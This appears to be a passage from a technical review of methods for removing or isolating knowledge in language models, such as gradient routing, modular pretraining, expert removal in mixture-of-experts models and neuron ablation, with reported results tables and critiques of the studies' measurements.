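Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on the other subjects. But this compares the finished SGTM model with partly trained filtered models. Among finished models, the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and damaged the other subjects far less. The researchers accept that filtering might be practical in this setting. They argue for SGTM because much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few texts that a filter misses, which this experiment can't test.

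The loss on biology rose across many tokens, so the model had lost more than some technical terms. Repeating the experiment with military history and warfare as the target gave similar results.

### Removed or only suppressed

A high loss on biology doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, so Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning test, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for PISCES. Shilov's team fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until the biology loss fell to the ordinary model's level.

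For comparison, they used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the fine-tuning method that PISCES competed with earlier. RMU starts from a fully trained model and minimises

‖h − cu‖² on target text + α‖h − h₀‖² on other text

where h is the hidden state at one layer, h₀ is the hidden state before the edit, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. On biology texts, this pushes the hidden states toward a meaningless vector. On other texts, it keeps them where they were.

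| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed two-thirds of that to catch up, which is close to relearning the subject, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. This is strong evidence that RMU mostly suppressed the knowledge. SGTM's result matches that of models trained without biology articles, so most of the knowledge seems to be absent from the SGTM model.

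SGTM's general loss was slightly higher than the filtered models', and a worse model might also learn more slowly. The researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weak filter. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow. With any removal method, a user can still supply the missing biology in the prompt.

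### Choosing the subject before training

Before training starts, the developer has to choose the subject, label texts about it, and decide how many weights to reserve. If a different subject later turns out to be dangerous, it has no weights of its own, so removing it would mean retraining the model or editing shared weights. The subject's boundaries are also fixed, so a developer who reserved weights for biology can't later delete only virology.

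Separation can also weaken the complete model. In the Wikipedia experiment, text labelled as biology could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, too few to learn the subject well. Before the deletion, the model's biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. This defeats the purpose of keeping a complete version for medical researchers, though it hardly matters if nobody will use that version. Shilov and colleagues reduced the 85% to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights. The deletion then removed less, leaving a biology loss equivalent to training with 88% less compute instead of 99%.

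*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each MLP for every subject. Virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. A developer can then switch the modules on or off in any combination. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gave nearly the same results as five models trained on separately filtered data. GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

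When every text had a label, training the main model on filtered text and then adding a separate LoRA for each subject worked about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when half of the labels were missing. Without its modules, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues attribute this difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also don't know whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

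### Moving knowledge that a model already has

Most developers who want to remove a subject already have a trained model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters by freezing their weights and directing further learning into added adapters. Deleting an adapter can undo that later training, but it can't remove knowledge already stored in the frozen weights.

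Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move existing knowledge instead. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses a few experts for each token:

1. In each layer, REX finds the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. It adds a copy of each as a removable expert and scales down the original, in most cases by half.
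2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the removable experts, and general text only the original ones, with the removable experts switched off. Two additional penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the removable experts and general tokens elsewhere.
3. It deletes the removable experts.
4. It applies RMU to some of the remaining experts as a cleanup.

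Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters or a similar design. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material. The table gives scores in percent.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
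| Removable experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, but with the experts put back during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Before the RMU cleanup, the models kept 65% to 84% of their original advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there, and RMU accounts for most of the drop to near chance. REX's choice of experts did matter, since deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

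REX therefore copies knowledge more than it moves it. When Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back into the cleaned Qwen model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, so those experts did contain what the model needed to answer. In this model, however, the training in step 2 changed only the router and the original experts. The removable experts remained copies of existing experts with a little added noise.

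In Qwen and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after the cleanup returned scores almost exactly to their levels before RMU, although the new text contained no life science. Fine-tuning undid the suppression from RMU but not the removal from deleting the experts. In Gemma, part of the RMU effect also remained.

REX's best results, in the last row, come from fine-tuning with the removable experts in place and deleting them afterwards. New hazardous knowledge tends to collect in those experts, so it is deleted with them. Only a developer who still has the experts can do this. The row above, with scores between 56% and 65%, applies to someone who downloads the public model and fine-tunes it.

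REX also damages nearby subjects. In Qwen, accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9% after the cleanup, while accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. RMU was not the main cause, since accuracy on the biology and health subjects in Intern-S2 was 85.8% after RMU alone, compared with 68.2% after REX. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons but keep a model that can help doctors would not want most of that extra loss.

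## Removing groups of experts from a mixture-of-experts model

REX deletes experts that its developers added to a model for that purpose. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, most experts are inactive for any given token. If some of them were used only for one language or skill, a researcher could remove that language or skill without special training by deleting those experts.

### Experts and routing

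In each layer, a router gives every expert a score, or logit, based on the residual-stream vector h. It keeps the k experts with the highest logits and turns those logits into weights g with the softmax function. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the stream:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Command A+, an open model from Cohere, has one shared expert and 128 others, of which the router selects 8 for each token. The model therefore uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters per token.

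The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only partly separate. Each expert has its own weights, and one that the router doesn't choose can't affect that layer's output. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the design to a brain with specialised regions. But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, and they usually share the attention layers too. Training also doesn't normally require the router to send each subject to its own experts.

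Heavy use of an expert also doesn't prove that the model needs it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) removed the seven active experts with the largest weights from OLMoE, a small open model, one layer at a time. The median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every layer tested. The average rise reached 0.43 nats at layer 15 because the loss rose sharply on a minority of tokens. At one position in twenty, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats.

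### Six families of experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts in Command A+ serve one language or skill. They pre-registered the test, which means that they fixed the groups and their expected roles before removing any of them. The test had four steps:

1. They ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how much the router used each expert.
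2. For each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and three capabilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning), they selected the 16 experts that the router most favoured on that kind of text. They called each group a family.
3. They removed one family at a time by setting its logits to −∞, so the router had to choose other experts.
4. They measured the damage to the family's own language or capability and to the others, and compared it with the damage from removing 16 random experts.

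Suppose a router chooses two of four experts, whose logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher masks the first expert, the second and third get those weights instead. The layer still produces a weighted average of expert outputs, which should disturb later layers less than an output of zero would. But the replacement expert may perform some of the same computation as the masked one, which can hide what the masked expert contributed.

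A family counted as a module if its on-target effect exceeded the average effect of about ten random removals by more than two standard deviations and its worst off-target effect was at most a third of its on-target effect. The table gives rises in loss, in nats per token.

| Family | On-target effect | Random limit | Worst off-target effect | Off-target / on-target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
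| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Passes by 0.002 nats |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 0.22 | Passes |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fails by 0.009 nats |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fails |

Because Spanish and code were close to the limit, Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that allows for statistical error. The top of the 95% confidence interval for the off-target effect must be below a third of the bottom of the interval for the on-target effect. Only Arabic passed this test. For Spanish, the bottom of the on-target interval is 1.23 nats, a third of which is 0.41, so even the estimated off-target effect of 0.43 is too large.

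A family that fails the stricter rule is not necessarily entangled. Mathematics had a lower ratio than Arabic, but its effects were small compared with their statistical error. Each language or capability had only 80 to 150 test items, and mathematics might have passed with a larger sample.

### What the one-third rule leaves out

Even removing the Arabic family substantially damages the model's English. It raised perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, but it also raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats, a 54% increase in perplexity. A ratio can show that an edit is selective even when the collateral damage is too large for any practical use.

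Some of that damage probably comes from removing an eighth of the experts, regardless of which ones. Random removals could raise the loss on Arabic by up to about 0.64 nats. The rule compares the on-target effect with that of random removals but doesn't subtract their effect from the off-target damage. A family can therefore fail because of damage that any removal of that size would cause.

The rule also misses some damage, because the table compares languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities. For example, the Arabic result doesn't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or code.

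The families may also be cruder than necessary. The paper describes each one as a set of 16 expert numbers and masks them in every layer, so removing expert 30 apparently removes the expert with that number in all 32 layers. The numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer may have nothing in common with expert 30 in the next. Choosing the experts separately in each layer might produce more selective families.

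### Different measurements, different verdicts

The Spanish family passed clearly on one set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles, which the table uses, removing it also harmed the model's Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share 2 of their 16 experts, but Salomone and colleagues did not test whether those two caused the damage.

For mathematics and code, the result depends on what the researchers measured:

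| Family | Measure | On-target effect | Off-target effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Loss on correct solutions | 0.37 nats | 0.08 nats (general reasoning) | 0.22 |
| | Accuracy of answers | 16 points | 11 points (general reasoning) | 0.69 |
| Code | Loss on correct solutions | 0.49 nats | 0.17 nats (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| | Loss on the text of problems | 1.29 nats | 0.62 nats (mathematics) | 0.48 |
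| | Accuracy of answers | 0 points | – | – |

Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share experts that matter only when the model has to work out an answer. Predicting a supplied solution would not require those experts, so the loss on solutions would not reflect the damage. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy results are weak evidence for it. The mathematics test had 25 questions, so a 16-point drop is four questions. The general test had 80 questions and the code test 60, and the researchers ran each test only once. The code result might therefore mean that the model can solve problems without its code experts, or that the test was too small to show a drop in accuracy.

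The main tests used a version of Command A+ compressed to 4-bit weights. When the researchers repeated the removals at full precision, Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule. Spanish, which had barely passed the simpler rule in the main tests, failed it by 0.015 nats.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain why Arabic is especially easy to separate. It suggests that the reason is Arabic's distinct script and vocabulary, but Chinese also has its own, and it had the highest ratio in the main table.

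How heavily the router used an expert was also a poor guide to its importance. Masking up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across different kinds of text lowered general-reasoning accuracy by only about 11 points, the same drop as from masking the 16 mathematics experts.

The study has no negative control, such as a model known to lack modules, so the rate of false positives is unknown. Its positive control was Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found different experts for languages and tasks. The method also found this difference, with a routing overlap of 0.60 between the experts for different languages and 0.19 between those for languages and tasks. The paper doesn't report the effects of removing experts from Qwen, so the control supports the method of finding families more than the test of whether they are selective. All the removals were in one model, so the result of one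 module in six can't be used as an estimate for other models.

### Training the modules in

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned the modules their roles during training. Their design, MiCRo, has four modules in every layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on four networks in the human brain. Each module starts as a copy of a whole layer from an existing model, including its attention heads, and a router sends each token to one of the four. The training has three stages:

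1. A language model labels every sentence in 3,055 worked answers with one of the four roles. Each module then trains on the tokens with its label.
2. The researchers freeze the modules and train the router on the same answers.
3. They train the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no labels and no rule to keep the modules separate.

The modules mostly kept their roles through the third stage. Removing the logic module greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social module slightly raised them. Removing the language module lowered scores on nearly every test. In early layers the router sends most tokens to the language module whatever the subject, so the other modules depend on its output. The language module therefore can't be removed without damaging the rest of the model, even though it has a clear role.

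AlKhamissi and colleagues chart these effects but don't compute a ratio of off-target to on-target damage. They also trained a control with the same four copies per layer but without the labelled stages. They report only that control's best score after removing at most one module, so it is unclear whether its modules were less selective than MiCRo's.

The table compares accuracy, in percent, with both the control and an ordinary model.

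| Starting model | Design | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| | Control | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Control | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

MiCRo usually did better than the control, so assigning roles to the modules seems to help. But the larger MiCRo model scored 3.2 points below the ordinary model on MMLU, even though it stores four copies of every layer.

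The method also depends on copying the attention heads. When the researchers copied only the MLPs and shared the attention, as standard mixture-of-experts models do, the modules specialised in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model or a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model. No one has shown that MiCRo works with a starting model larger than 3 billion parameters.

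### Modules that nobody trained

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue that similar modules form without any such training. They studied six ordinary transformers without experts, ranging from 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every MLP neuron, the researchers estimated how much it contributes to the right answer:

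score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when that neuron changes. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average overlap between two tasks' sets (the neurons in both as a share of those in either) was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

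They then took the neurons found with one task and tested the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with the values they take on the altered version of the new prompt. The table gives average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Off-target / on-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
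| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 0.26 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

The difference between domains was statistically significant for all but social reasoning. One strength of the design is that the researchers measured the on-target effect on tasks they had not used to choose the neurons. They also applied the method for finding neurons to GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The method separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning, so it doesn't find four modules in every model.

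The replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer, so the effects look larger than those of an ordinary removal. When the researchers used average activations in Qwen2.5-32B instead, replacing the neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on other physical tasks and 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. Replacing the neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on other formal tasks and 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. The gap between tasks in the same domain and tasks in other domains was smaller, but it did not disappear.

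### Do the findings conflict?

The three studies used different kinds of edit and counted damage differently.

| | Command A+ | MiCRo | Ordinary transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part removed | 16 of 128 experts | One of four modules | 0.1% of MLP neurons |
| Reason for choosing it | The router uses it | Training gave it a role | It affects the answer |
| Off-target damage | Worst result | Separate benchmark scores | Average over tasks |

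It is much easier to keep the average off-target effect low than the worst one. Removing the neurons for physical reasoning lowered scores on the 37 tasks in other domains by 4.14 points on average. The average would be the same if scores on five of those tasks fell by about 31 points and the other 32 did not change. The worst off-target effect would then be nearly twice the on-target one, and the neurons would fail the one-third rule by a wide margin.

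The size of the removal matters as well. Han and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5-32B with different numbers of neurons:

| Share of neurons | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.04 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.20 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.64 | 0.39 |

At 5%, the neurons would fail the one-third rule even if it used average damage instead of the worst result. The Command A+ test removed 12.5% of the experts the router can choose. The results are therefore compatible, because a model can have small sets of neurons that mostly serve one domain while the much larger groups of experts that a router favours serve several.

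Experts may be the wrong units to remove. If the neurons for mathematics are spread over many experts, deleting whole experts will miss some of them and remove neurons that other subjects need. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tested removing neurons chosen from all the experts in a layer. Removing the 10% that mattered most for code lowered scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in six models. Removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered them by at most five points. But the researchers tested each edited model only on the targeted subject, so the edit might have destroyed the model's other abilities.

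*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) includes a better control. It looks for the experts behind single facts by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the experts chosen for each question left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language, though it could still answer the other 82% in at least one. In the control, removing experts chosen for a different question had an effect only 2 to 3 percentage points above that of removing random experts, so the chosen experts were fairly specific to their questions.

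A direct test would compare removing neurons with removing whole experts from the same mixture-of-experts model. It would choose both by their effect on the answer, remove enough of each to cause the same on-target damage, and measure the worst off-target results of each.

### Damage symptom by symptom

A rise in loss doesn't show what has gone wrong with the text. A model without its Arabic experts, for example, might make grammatical errors in English, lose track of the subject or repeat itself. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* distinguishes such failures with a test adapted from those used to assess aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The researchers zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix at a time in five models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model then checked each output for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words, unclear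 meaning and false starts.

Damage to attention and damage to MLPs caused symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of outputs, respectively. MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word form. Damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, and damage to layers a little past the middle caused more false starts and halting text.

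These differences are small. The rate of unclear meaning after MLP damage was 2.2 points above the average for all damaged models. The scores also depend on the judge. The broad contrast between attention and MLPs held with a different judge, but some of the findings about individual symptoms did not. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the test may miss the effects of small edits to large models.

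Han and colleagues asked a model how heat changes a rubber band after zeroing the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning. Zeroing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. This was a single question, and they have not reported how often the pattern occurs. Removing each family of experts and scoring many such answers separately for grammar and reasoning would show which kind of damage the rise in loss reflects.
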